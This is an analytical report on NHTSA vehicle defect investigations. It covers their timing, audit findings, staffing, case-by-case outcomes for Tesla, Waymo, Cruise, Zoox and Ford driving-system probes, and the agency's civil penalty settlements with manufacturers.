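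NHTSA had agreed to give a written justification whenever a case would run late. *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, examined whether it had done so in 24 late preliminary evaluations and nine late engineering analyses from April 2012 to December 2013. Sixteen of the evaluations and seven of the analyses had no justification, and the director of the investigating office had signed off on none of the 33. By then NHTSA had formally completed all ten of the 2011 recommendations, but the auditors judged that it was consistently applying only three.

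The 2015 audit followed the ignition-switch recall. Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) reports that in 2007, seven years before the recall, the office had first looked at airbags that failed to deploy in GM cars. The audit made 17 recommendations, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2016), a firm that researches vehicle safety. In late 2016, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General still listed some of them as open, including one on the quality of the data that manufacturers submit.

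The 2023 audit made 12 more. NHTSA accepted ten, accepted one in part and rejected one, which called for a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers. All 12 were open when the audit came out, although NHTSA told The Wall Street Journal's *NHTSA Failed to Complete Defect Probes in Timely Manner, Government Audit Finds* that it had already carried out most of them. The history of the 2011 recommendations is a reason for caution about such statements. The newspaper had also calculated that the average age of NHTSA's open investigations was the highest in the agency's 52 years. (That average covers only unfinished cases, which include the slowest ones, so it overstates how long a typical new case will take.)

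One recommendation has clearly had an effect. The auditors asked NHTSA to decide whether its targets were realistic, and the agency replied that it had revised them. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* now gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation (up from four), eight months for a recall query, 18 months for an engineering analysis (up from 12) and four months for a petition.

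In the complete record, the average preliminary evaluation and the average engineering analysis would both meet the new targets, though the analysis only barely. So a higher share of cases closing on time would not necessarily mean the office had become faster. Even the new target for preliminary evaluations may be optimistic, since the two recent ones on windshield wipers and steering parts each ran about two months past it.

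### What gets a case opened

The 2015 audit found that the office decided whether to open a case by weighing the rate of complaints, the severity of the hazard and whether anyone had identified a cause. According to National Law Review, staff did not agree on how to apply these factors and had no detailed guidance. The office has since adopted scores for severity and frequency, but the 2023 audit found that it often left them out. Of 182 possible defects under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score.

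Even a high score did not lead quickly to an investigation. The auditors followed the ten possible defects with the highest priority scores, two from each of the office's five vehicle divisions. More than eight months later the office was still reviewing five of them, including three with a red rating, and had not opened an investigation. The average age of the ten was 771 days.

Publicity also matters. Officials told the auditors that a problem could be of "high interest" because the media had covered it or because it involved driver-assistance technology. In one division, more than half of the issues opened between October 2021 and April 2022 concerned a single manufacturer whose vehicles have such technology. NHTSA notes that high interest does not necessarily mean high risk.

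NHTSA has no minimum number of complaints for opening an investigation. In November 2026, it opened a preliminary evaluation of Chicco child seats after five reports that a magnetic chest clip had broken into small pieces, one of which a child had put in their mouth. It opened another on Ford Explorers after eight complaints and four manufacturer reports of burns from side airbags. In the same month, it opened the engineering analysis of Honda engines with 701 complaints. So a small number of complaints doesn't necessarily mean that a case is weak, particularly if the reports describe injuries.

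Many problems are reported long before they become cases. Damavandi and Astvansh found a median of 567 days between the first complaint and the opening of an investigation, and the median rose over the years. NHTSA opened files on four petitions in late October and November 2026, between 60 and 132 days after the date of the petition or its receipt. The longest delay was for a petition about engine failures in Ford vans and trucks, which arrived on June 13. NHTSA opened that file after the 120 days that the law allows for a decision had passed.

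### What gets a case upgraded

The complete record gives a rough idea of how cases that reach an engineering analysis differ from the rest. It is better to compare preliminary evaluations when they close with engineering analyses when they open, because these are about the same point in an investigation. Comparing both when they open would be misleading, because an engineering analysis usually opens months after the preliminary evaluation does, when more complaints have come in.

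| Average per case | Preliminary evaluations at closing | Engineering analyses at opening |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 252,014 | 799,508 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 74 | 105 |
| Complaints to the manufacturer | 224 | 325 |
| Injuries reported | 6 | 10 |
| Deaths reported | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The engineering analyses had, on average, over 40% more complaints and three times as many vehicles. The difference between upgraded cases and the others is probably larger, since the first column includes evaluations that NHTSA later upgraded. But a few very large cases may account for much of the gap in vehicles, since the 71 analyses that closed during the period averaged only 474,786 vehicles at closing. These averages also don't control for other factors, and they don't show whether complaints lead to an upgrade or just accompany larger fleets.

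### What speeds up or slows down a recall

Business researchers have mostly studied recalls rather than investigations. The supplement to Damavandi and Astvansh's paper summarizes this work, giving the data and the direction of each result but not its size. A forecaster can use these results to decide whether to raise or lower an estimate, but not by how much.

Eilert and colleagues (2017) measured the time from the opening of an investigation to the recall in 381 NHTSA defect investigations from 1999 to 2012. Recalls took longer when the hazard was more severe. This effect was weaker for brands with a better record of reliability or more past recalls, and stronger for companies with a more varied range of brands. Manufacturers may contest recalls for deadly defects longer because those recalls expose them to more lawsuits. Since the study measured only the time to a recall, it can't show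 whether investigations of severe hazards are more or less likely to end in one.

Ni and Huang (2018) measured the time to recall from an earlier point, when the manufacturer discovered the defect, using 1,251 recalls from 2000 to 2012. Manufacturers with more past recalls were quicker. Recalls took longer when someone outside the company had reported the defect, when a supplier was responsible, when the fault was in the design or when it affected more models. Majid and Bapuji (2018) found that companies with headquarters outside the United States took longer than American ones to recall a vehicle after making it. Both studies used data from 2012 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about faults that a manufacturer can fix with a software update.

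Complaints seem to predict recalls. Geiger and colleagues (2022) studied 526 recalls across 19 makes and found that a recall was more likely after a year with more complaints. Çolak and Bray (2016) used complaints about 49 brands to model the decision to recall as a game between the manufacturer and the regulator, and concluded that manufacturers recall vehicles to stop further defect reports rather than to preempt a recall that NHTSA would otherwise force. If they are right, continuing complaints make a recall more likely even when the investigation seems to have stalled.

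Singh and Grewal (2023) looked at 678 recalls by 16 manufacturers from 2008 to 2016 and found that companies that spent more on lobbying the regulator had fewer recalls, both voluntary and involuntary. The link was weaker for severe defects and for defects with more media coverage. Lobbying could have reduced recalls, or companies that lobby more could differ in other ways.

None of these studies estimates the chance that an open investigation will end in a recall. Damavandi and Astvansh's spreadsheets would make such an estimate possible, since they also give the number of vehicles and the complaints and injuries when each investigation opened.

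### Why NHTSA opened fewer cases after 2015

New investigations fell from 65 in 2015 to 28 in 2016 and then stayed low. Damavandi and Astvansh mention a conjecture by *Consumer Reports* that Donald Trump's presidency may explain this pattern, and CBT News reports that defect investigations fell to "near all-time lows" in his first term. Trump took office in January 2017, so his administration could have kept the number low but did not cause the initial fall.

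The year 2015 was not unusually busy. If three quarters of the 628 cases date from before 2016, the average for 2009 to 2014 was close to 70 a year. Preliminary evaluations fell along with petitions and queries. The inspector general counted an average of 18 new preliminary evaluations a year from 2015 to 2017, and subtracting the later years from the complete record leaves roughly 40 a year before 2015.

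A staff shortage probably does not explain the low numbers that followed. The office's vehicle divisions and two supporting divisions grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, an increase of 63%. New preliminary evaluations still averaged only 17 a year from 2018 to 2021, and engineering analyses fell from five a year to four. The auditors also found that investigations took a long time despite the extra staff. The added employees may have done other work, since complaints rose from at least 40,000 a year in the early 2010s to more than 75,000 in 2019.

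The 2016 reorganization and the early talks with manufacturers fit the timing of the earlier drop best, but this is NHTSA's own explanation, and nobody has tested it against the alternatives. The further drop to 12 cases in 2020 probably has a separate cause, which Damavandi and Astvansh suggest is the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Staffing and openings in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA's staff grew again, from 675 employees in 2023 to 805 in fiscal 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In February 2025 the agency laid off 4% of its staff (Shepardson, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*, 2025). Larger losses followed when the government offered employees money to leave. By July, NHTSA was losing more than a quarter of its workforce, according to data the Transportation Department gave Congress (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees*, 2025).

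Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency had 554 active employees in January 2026, down 30% from a peak of 790 in 2024. In February 2025, an agency spokesman defended the first layoffs by saying that NHTSA had grown by 30% under the previous administration and was still considerably larger than four years earlier. That growth implies that the agency had about 620 employees beforehand, so by January 2026 it was smaller than before it grew.

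These figures cover all of NHTSA, most of which doesn't investigate defects. Kids and Car Safety, an advocacy group, says the agency dismissed several members of the defects office in 2025, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had cut no safety-critical employees. Neither gives the number of defect investigators who remain. The workload has not shrunk, as NHTSA received 76,304 complaints from vehicle owners between April 2025 and March 2026, slightly more than in 2019.

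The total number of new cases has not fallen. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is numbered AQ26002, which indicates that the agency had opened at least two audit queries in 2026. With the 36 other cases, that makes at least 38, compared with 34 in 2019. But 14 of the 2026 cases are petitions, and only nine are preliminary evaluations, which the office itself chooses to open. Nine is about half the yearly average from 2015 to 2021 and less than a third of the number in 2024.

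Staff numbers and the administration changed within months of each other, so these counts can't show which change caused the fall in preliminary evaluations. The effect on outcomes is also unclear. If the office now opens only its strongest cases, more than half of them could end in a recall. If it has lost the engineers it needs to test vehicles and argue with manufacturers, cases could last longer and more of them could close without a recall. For a case open now, there is better support for the risk of delay than for the risk of closing without a recall, because investigations were already running long when the agency had more people.

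## Investigations of driver-assistance and driverless systems, case by case

A forecaster can compare an open case about software that drives a car with a smaller, more similar set of past cases. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened at least 13 defect investigations into the driving systems of five companies: Tesla, Waymo, Ford, Zoox (Amazon's driverless-taxi company) and Cruise (General Motors' former driverless-taxi company). It also opened recall queries into two of the resulting recalls.

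Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox built driverless systems, which do all the driving within a limited area, usually with nobody at the wheel.

| Company and alleged defect | Case | Opened | Upgraded | Ending, or latest known step | Days |
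|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: Autopilot and automatic braking | PE16007 | June 28, 2016 | no | Closed January 19, 2017, no recall | 205 |
| Tesla: Autopilot lets drivers stop paying attention | PE21020, EA22002 | August 13, 2021 | June 8, 2022 | Recall December 12, 2023; closed April 25, 2024 | 986 |
| Tesla: whether the Autopilot recall worked | RQ24009 | April 25, 2024 | no | Information request, May 6, 2024 | open |
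| Tesla: unexpected braking | PE22002 | February 16, 2022 | no | Closed June 29, 2026, no recall | 1,594 |
| Tesla: Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | PE24031, EA26002 | October 17, 2024 | March 18, 2026 | Information request, July 2, 2026 | open |
| Tesla: Smart Summon crashes | PE24033 | January 6, 2025 | no | Closed April 3, 2026, after six software updates, no recall | 452 |
| Tesla: Full Self-Driving traffic violations | PE25012 | October 7, 2025 | no | Meetings with Tesla, early 2026 | open |
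| Waymo: collisions and unexpected behavior | PE24016 | May 13, 2024 | no | Recalls June 2024 and May 2025; closed July 25, 2025 | 438 |
| Waymo: passing stopped school buses | PE25013 | October 17, 2025 | no | Recall December 10, 2025 | 54 to the recall |
| Waymo: whether the school-bus recall worked | Recall query | November 2026 | no | Just opened | open |
| Waymo: child struck near a school | PE26001 | January 28, 2026 | no | Opened | open |
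| Cruise: hard braking | PE22014 | December 12, 2022 | no | Recall August 9, 2024; closed August 20, 2024 | 617 |
| Cruise: driving near pedestrians | PE23018 | October 2023 | no | Recall November 2023; closed January 2025 | about 450 |
| Zoox: hard braking | PE24015 | May 10, 2024 | no | Recall March 13, 2025; closed March 31, 2025 | 325 |
| Ford: BlueCruise and stopped vehicles | PE24012, EA25001 | April 2024 | January 2025 | Upgraded | open |

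Most of the dates come from NHTSA's opening and closing summaries. A case listed as open may have closed since its latest known step. For upgraded cases, the day count covers both stages.

The table leaves out petitions and audit queries. In August 2025, for example, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query into why Tesla had submitted crash reports late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counted the query as one of three federal investigations into Full Self-Driving, but the query concerns reporting duties, not a defect.

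The table also omits cases about ordinary automatic emergency braking, which many cars without a driving system have. One of these, listed in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), lasted 447 days.

### Smart Summon and unexpected braking

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets owners use a phone app to bring an empty parked car to them. The office opened its case after one complaint and at least three media reports of cars hitting posts or parked vehicles, along with 12 complaints about an older version, according to NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025). The case covered about 2.6 million vehicles. Tesla had reported none of these crashes under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to tell NHTSA about crashes involving driving systems on publicly accessible roads.

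Nine days after the case opened, Tesla released two software updates to help the system detect a blocked camera. It released two more that month for snow and condensation, and another on February 6 to improve how cars responded to moving gates. A sixth, in November 2025, added a separate neural network for detecting objects. Some of the updates addressed conditions seen in particular crashes. In two crashes, cars with snow over their cameras drove through parking lots and hit parked vehicles, and in another, a car hit a gate arm at a garage exit.

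NHTSA counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries before closing the case. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had found the updates adequate. But NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) states that the agency closed the case because incidents were rare and minor. The updates might not have been enough to avoid a recall if someone had been hurt.

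Five of the six updates came within a month of the opening, but the case stayed open for another 14 months. The date of an informal fix can therefore be a poor predictor of when a case will close.

The investigation of unexpected braking followed the same pattern over a longer period. Drivers complained that their Teslas suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour on highways with nothing ahead. NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened the case in February 2022, and reports eventually covered about 25,900 vehicles, mostly from Tesla's own records. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at the problem.

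NHTSA sent Tesla information requests in May 2022 and July 2024. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and the agency found no collisions. It closed the case in June 2026 after more than four years, citing the low hazard.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the case as closed "without a manufacturer action", though its summary mentions the two updates. The Smart Summon case is labeled "closed with manufacturer Over-the-Air (OTA) updates". Anyone sorting cases by these labels would count the first as closed without action and the second as an informal fix, although Tesla updated its software in both.

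### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened a case on October 17. It knew of only this incident, which involved no crash, but judged earlier ones highly likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). This is probably the case that Sidley described as based solely on a media report, so the evidence looked thin at first.

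The school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented 19 incidents involving Waymo vehicles and school buses. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving near the buses at the times the district had requested, and whether it would file a recall for any software fix.

Waymo had updated its software on November 17, but the district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made fixes. NHTSA sent a formal information request on December 3. Two days later Waymo announced a recall but said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would keep operating near schools (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). It filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10, which was 54 days after the case opened.

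On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software update would not have prevented the incident unless it changed how the car used the worker's answer.

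The district reported another incident two days later, and NHTSA's recall query followed in November, about 11 months after the recall.

### Other driverless cases

The 2024 investigation of Waymo began with 22 incidents, including 17 collisions, mostly with gates, chains and parked vehicles. In May, an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole. On June 10, four weeks after the investigation opened, Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles because they might not avoid a pole, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024), a copy of the recall record. The crash closely matched the subject of the investigation because it involved a fixed object, but Waymo might have filed the recall even without it.

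In May 2025 Waymo filed another recall, for 1,212 vehicles that might hit gates and chains. Government Technology reported at least 16 such collisions since 2022 and said the whole fleet was already using the corrected software. *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the agency closed the case in July "without taking further action". A researcher who relied on that phrase might record the case as having no recalls, when it had two.

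Zoox also recalled software that it had already replaced. NHTSA had opened a case because Zoox vehicles braked suddenly and other road users ran into them. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the software contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox had updated all its affected vehicles by November 7, 2024, but did not file the recall until March 13, 2025. NHTSA closed the case 18 days later.

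NHTSA opened two investigations into Cruise. In the one on hard braking, the agency analyzed 7,632 reports and found ten crashes and four injuries (ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*). After 606 days, Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis, and the agency closed the case 11 days later. Cruise said it disagreed that a recall was necessary but agreed to one to resolve the matter, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The company was then trying to regain officials' confidence so it could carry paying passengers again.

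The other case concerned pedestrians. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise filed a recall the next month to change how its cars behave after a collision. NHTSA kept the case open and reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. It closed the case in January 2025, noting the recall and that Cruise had ceased operations.

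This is the only one of the 13 investigations connected to a known federal penalty. In September 2024 Cruise accepted a consent order from NHTSA and a $1.5 million penalty because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. The penalty was for the reporting, not the defect, so it came through a separate process from the recall.

### Autopilot

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot and the car's automatic emergency brakes. Investigators surveyed a dozen car makers and found none that had designed these brakes to respond to crossing traffic. In September, Tesla released an update that switched Autopilot off for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored its warnings.

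NHTSA closed the case in January 2017 after finding no defect trend. It wrote in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that closing a case did not mean no defect existed, and that it might act later.

NHTSA opened a new case in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot or the cruise control that is part of it had hit several vehicles at emergency scenes. That fall, Tesla updated Autopilot to detect emergency lights better in low light. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not filed a recall, according to Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*.

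The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022, after identifying 16 crashes at such scenes. In the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles about eight seconds before impact on average. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Krisher that in the upgrade document the agency all but called Tesla's way of keeping drivers attentive defective. The recall still took another 18 months.

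During that time the office reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car slid off a low-traction road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function.

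NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives evidence on whether drivers were paying attention. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes that investigators could time, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The office also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other companies and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that people could use almost anywhere. In the 2016 case, by contrast, investigators had compared Tesla's brakes with its competitors' and found them typical.

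NHTSA began discussing its findings with Tesla on October 16, 2023. Tesla disagreed with the findings but filed a recall of about two million vehicles 57 days later. NHTSA's analysis took far longer than these final negotiations.

The recall was a software update that enlarged the warnings on some models, checked drivers more strictly in certain situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also let drivers switch the system on with one pull of a stalk instead of two, to reduce confusion about whether the steering function was active.

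NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on April 25, 2024, and opened a recall query the same day. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the agency's concerns. Twenty cars had crashed with the new software installed, in the same three ways as before. When the agency's engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began. The one-pull option was off by default on existing cars, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also released other updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, but had not included them in the recall.

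Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy" (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*). The test results support his criticism better than the 20 crashes do, because with two million cars on the road, some crashes would have happened even if the update had cut the crash rate sharply. The agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would make it possible to calculate that rate. If the query is still open in December 2026, it will have lasted more than two and a half years, much longer than the current eight-month target.

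### The open cases

NHTSA opened its case on Full Self-Driving in poor visibility after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026 it had counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software warned the driver immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla estimated that its latest update might have affected three of the nine (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)). The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles.

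Electrek called this the kind of investigation that ends in a recall. Within the table, though, the Autopilot case is the only upgraded one with a known outcome. In July 2026 NHTSA was still asking Tesla for basic evidence, including which cars had an update that Tesla says removes the effect of glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) also demands internal messages about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". (Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021.)

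The investigation of traffic violations started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most, cars using Full Self-Driving ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic (NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025)). Several occurred at one intersection in Maryland, where Tesla has since made a change. According to Electrek, Tesla received several extensions to provide data. The audits suggest that such extensions make a late closing more likely.

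Waymo's other open case started with a single crash in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place. That may be harder to settle than whether a car must stop for a school bus, because no specific traffic rule covers it.

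NHTSA investigated Ford after two fatal crashes in which Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles at night. It upgraded the investigation after about nine months, sooner than in either Tesla case.

### How often and how fast the cases ended

Of the 13 original investigations, nine have a known outcome, and six of those nine (67%) led to a recall. Recall queries are treated as follow-ups and not counted separately.

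| | Known outcome | Recall | No recall | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless systems (Waymo, Cruise, Zoox) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Driver assistance (Tesla, Ford) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The 67% may be slightly high because it includes the school-bus case, which has produced a recall but has no known closing date, and leaves out cases that are still open without a recall. Of the eight cases with a known closing date, five led to a recall, or 63%. If all 13 cases eventually have an outcome, the share with a recall will be between 46% (six of 13) and 77% (ten of 13).

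The 54% rate in the complete record counts every case number separately. Counted the same way, five of the 11 closed case numbers in these investigations led to a recall, or 45%. Much of the difference from 63% comes from the three upgraded preliminary evaluations. Adding the school-bus case raises the rate to six of 12, or 50%.

These figures cover too few cases to show whether driving software has a different recall rate from other vehicle defects. If the 6 of 9 were a random sample of many similar cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

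All five driverless cases led to a recall, but only one of the four driver-assistance cases did. If the six recalls had fallen at random among the nine cases, all five driverless cases would have been recalled about one time in 21. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because this split is one of several that a researcher could have looked for after seeing the results.

There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Driverless-taxi companies usually run their own fleets and can update every vehicle themselves. Their recalls covered between a few hundred and about 3,000 vehicles, and they needed officials' trust to keep or expand their services. Tesla's Autopilot recall covered two million cars that customers owned, and the company disputed the finding behind it.

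But all four finished driver-assistance cases are Tesla's, so the difference could reflect Tesla's approach to regulators rather than the type of system. Ford's case could provide the first evidence on this. For a new case about a driverless fleet, a forecast above 54% is reasonable, though five cases from three companies are too few to justify a forecast close to 100%.

The eight cases with a known closing date lasted a median of about 450 days and an average of about 630. The median is more than twice the 212 days in the complete record and longer than ForCar's 378 days for cases opened since 2015. Only the 2016 Autopilot case finished within eight months, NHTSA's current target for a preliminary evaluation.

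The open cases will probably raise the median. If none has closed since its latest known step, the four had been running on December 5, 2026, for 311 days (the child in Santa Monica), 424 (traffic violations), 779 (poor visibility) and about 950 (Ford). Even if all four closed that day, the median for the 12 cases would be about 450 days. If each lasted longer than the Autopilot case, the median would be about 800.

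In some of these cases, the company filed a recall long before the investigation closed. Three of the six recalls came within two months of the investigation's opening. Waymo filed its first recall 28 days into the 2024 investigation, Cruise filed its pedestrian recall within weeks, and the third was the school-bus recall. The others took 307 days (Zoox), 606 days (Cruise's hard braking) and 851 days (Autopilot).

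In the complete record, preliminary evaluations usually closed within days of the recall. But the 2024 Waymo case continued for 410 days after its first recall, and the Cruise pedestrian case for more than a year. So a forecast for a driverless company should allow for a recall in the first weeks, even if the case is likely to last more than a year.

The number of reports when an investigation opened was a poor guide to how it ended. The braking case had 314 complaints and closed without a recall, while the school-bus case had one media report. Complaints may predict recalls across large numbers of ordinary defects, as the studies in the previous section found, but in these cases it mattered more whether the behavior was clearly dangerous or illegal.

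### When a software update counts as a recall

In all nine cases with a known outcome, the company changed its software while the investigation was open. Three of the nine ended without a recall, and in those Tesla made the changes as ordinary updates. These companies update their software constantly, so many of the changes might have happened without an investigation. Still, forecasters should be much more confident that a company will change its software during an investigation than that it will file a recall.

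A recall adds legal duties to the update. In its letter acknowledging one of Waymo's 2025 recalls, NHTSA reminded the company that it must file eight quarterly progress reports and may not sell or deliver affected vehicles until it has fixed them. Quarterly reports are public and track how many vehicles have received the fix. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 recalled Autopilot cars, or 98.6%, by July 2025. The reports do not show whether the update prevents crashes, so NHTSA still needed the recall query to find that out.

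NHTSA does not accept that a company can avoid a recall by sending out the fix first. It asked Tesla in 2021 and Waymo in 2025 about filing recalls for updates. In the Autopilot query, the agency asked Tesla to explain why each update outside the recall was not included, and to give a technical or legal basis if it did not intend to file a recall. NHTSA has also accepted recalls for software that companies had already replaced, as with Zoox.

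NHTSA let Tesla fix Smart Summon without a recall because it judged the risk to be low. So whether the agency requires a recall depends on how dangerous the fault is, not on how the company repairs it. That is reasonable, although companies and investigators can disagree about which faults are dangerous enough. Cruise and Tesla both gave way and filed recalls while rejecting the agency's conclusions, so a recall does not necessarily mean that the company agreed with NHTSA.

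Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) put the word "recall" in quotation marks because Tesla made the repair by an over-the-air update, which suggests that the term exaggerates what happened. Koopman objects instead that a real recall can contain too weak a remedy. His objection is more serious for owners, because an update that reaches 98.6% of cars still does little good if it doesn't keep drivers' eyes on the road.

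Outsiders have trouble checking either kind of fix. In a June 2026 letter published by Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla redacts the details of crashes it reports under the Standing General Order, and that the order does not require companies to report mileage. They asked NHTSA to collect more data, including on incidents without a crash, such as passing a school bus. Without mileage, a fall in reported crashes could mean that an update worked or that people used the system less.

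For forecasting, a practical definition of a recall is an entry in NHTSA's recall database, with informal fixes recorded separately. By this definition, Tesla's Smart Summon and braking cases both count as "no recall", regardless of how their closings were labeled. Waymo's recalls count, even though the company called one of them voluntary and had already installed the software.

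## Consent orders and penalties against vehicle and product makers

Most of NHTSA's penalties against conventional car and parts makers have been for telling the agency too little, as Cruise did in its crash reports, or for recalling vehicles too late.

The evidence on these penalties is a list of settlements, so it leaves out every case in which nobody paid. It shows how large penalties are, what duties come with them and how long cases take to settle. Estimating how likely a penalty is also requires a count of investigations from another source.

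### NHTSA's penalties by year

NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements* covers money received since fiscal year 2014, and its *Civil Penalty Settlement Amounts* covers 1999 to 2013. Both have a row for each payment, so a company that pays in installments appears many times. The child seat maker Diono has 11 rows for a single agreement.

The table below counts each agreement once, in the year the company signed it, and includes sums that the company would owe only if it broke the terms. It omits penalties under a 2009 trade-in program for old cars. The 2024 row consists of the orders against Ford and Cruise, which are missing from NHTSA's list. The investigation counts come from Safety Research & Strategies' *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats* through 2018 and from Damavandi and Astvansh for 2019 and 2020.

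| Year | Investigations opened | Penalty agreements | Of $1 million or more | Total agreed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 94 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2010 | 78 | 5 | 3 | 48.8 |
| 2011 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 66 | 3 | 3 | 21.9 |
| 2013 | 56 | 6 | 2 | 19.1 |
| 2014 | 68 | 6 | 4 | 126.5 |
| 2015 | 65 | 11 | 10 | 467.7 |
| 2016 | 28 | 3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2017 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2018 | 34 | 1 | 0 | under 0.1 |
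| 2019 | 34 | 3 | 2 | 21.0 |
| 2020 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 240.1 |
| 2021 | no full count | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2022 | no full count | 3 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | no full count | 2 | 1 | 130.3 |
| 2024 | no full count | 2 | 2 | 166.5 |

The 2014 total was more than NHTSA had collected in its previous 43 years, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA's Automaker Fines Reach Historic Levels* (2015). The 2015 total was nearly four times as large. Outside those two years, a few orders account for almost all the money, so a yearly average would not be very useful.

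### What the large orders punished

| Company | Signed | Total ($ million) | Cash ($ million) | Main violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | May 2014 | 35.4 | 35.4 | Late recall; incomplete answers to the agency |
| Honda | December 2014 | 70 | 70 | Unreported deaths, injuries and warranty claims |
| Fiat Chrysler | July 2015 | 105 | 70 | Inadequate repairs; late notices to owners |
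| Takata | November 2015 | 200 | 70 due, about 20 received | Late defect reports |
| Fiat Chrysler | December 2015 | 70 | 70 | Unreported deaths and injuries |
| BMW | December 2015 | 40 | 10 | Late recall; late notices to owners |
| Hyundai and Kia | November 2020 | 210 | 81 | Late recalls; inaccurate reports |
| Volvo Group | January 2023 | 130 | 65 | Late recalls; reporting failures |
| Ford | November 2024 | 165 | 65 | Late recall; incomplete information |

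According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Honda's penalty was for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, along with certain warranty claims, and not for any particular defect.

Of the 39 agreements that companies signed from 2014 to 2023, 26 concerned late or inadequate recalls or missing reports, and these account for more than 99% of the penalty money. Nine were with dealers and a rental company that sold or rented out recalled vehicles without repairing them, and four concerned uncertified tires or improperly imported vehicles. Only one of the 39, with the equipment maker Ricon, lists the sale of a defective product as a violation, and it also lists a late recall.

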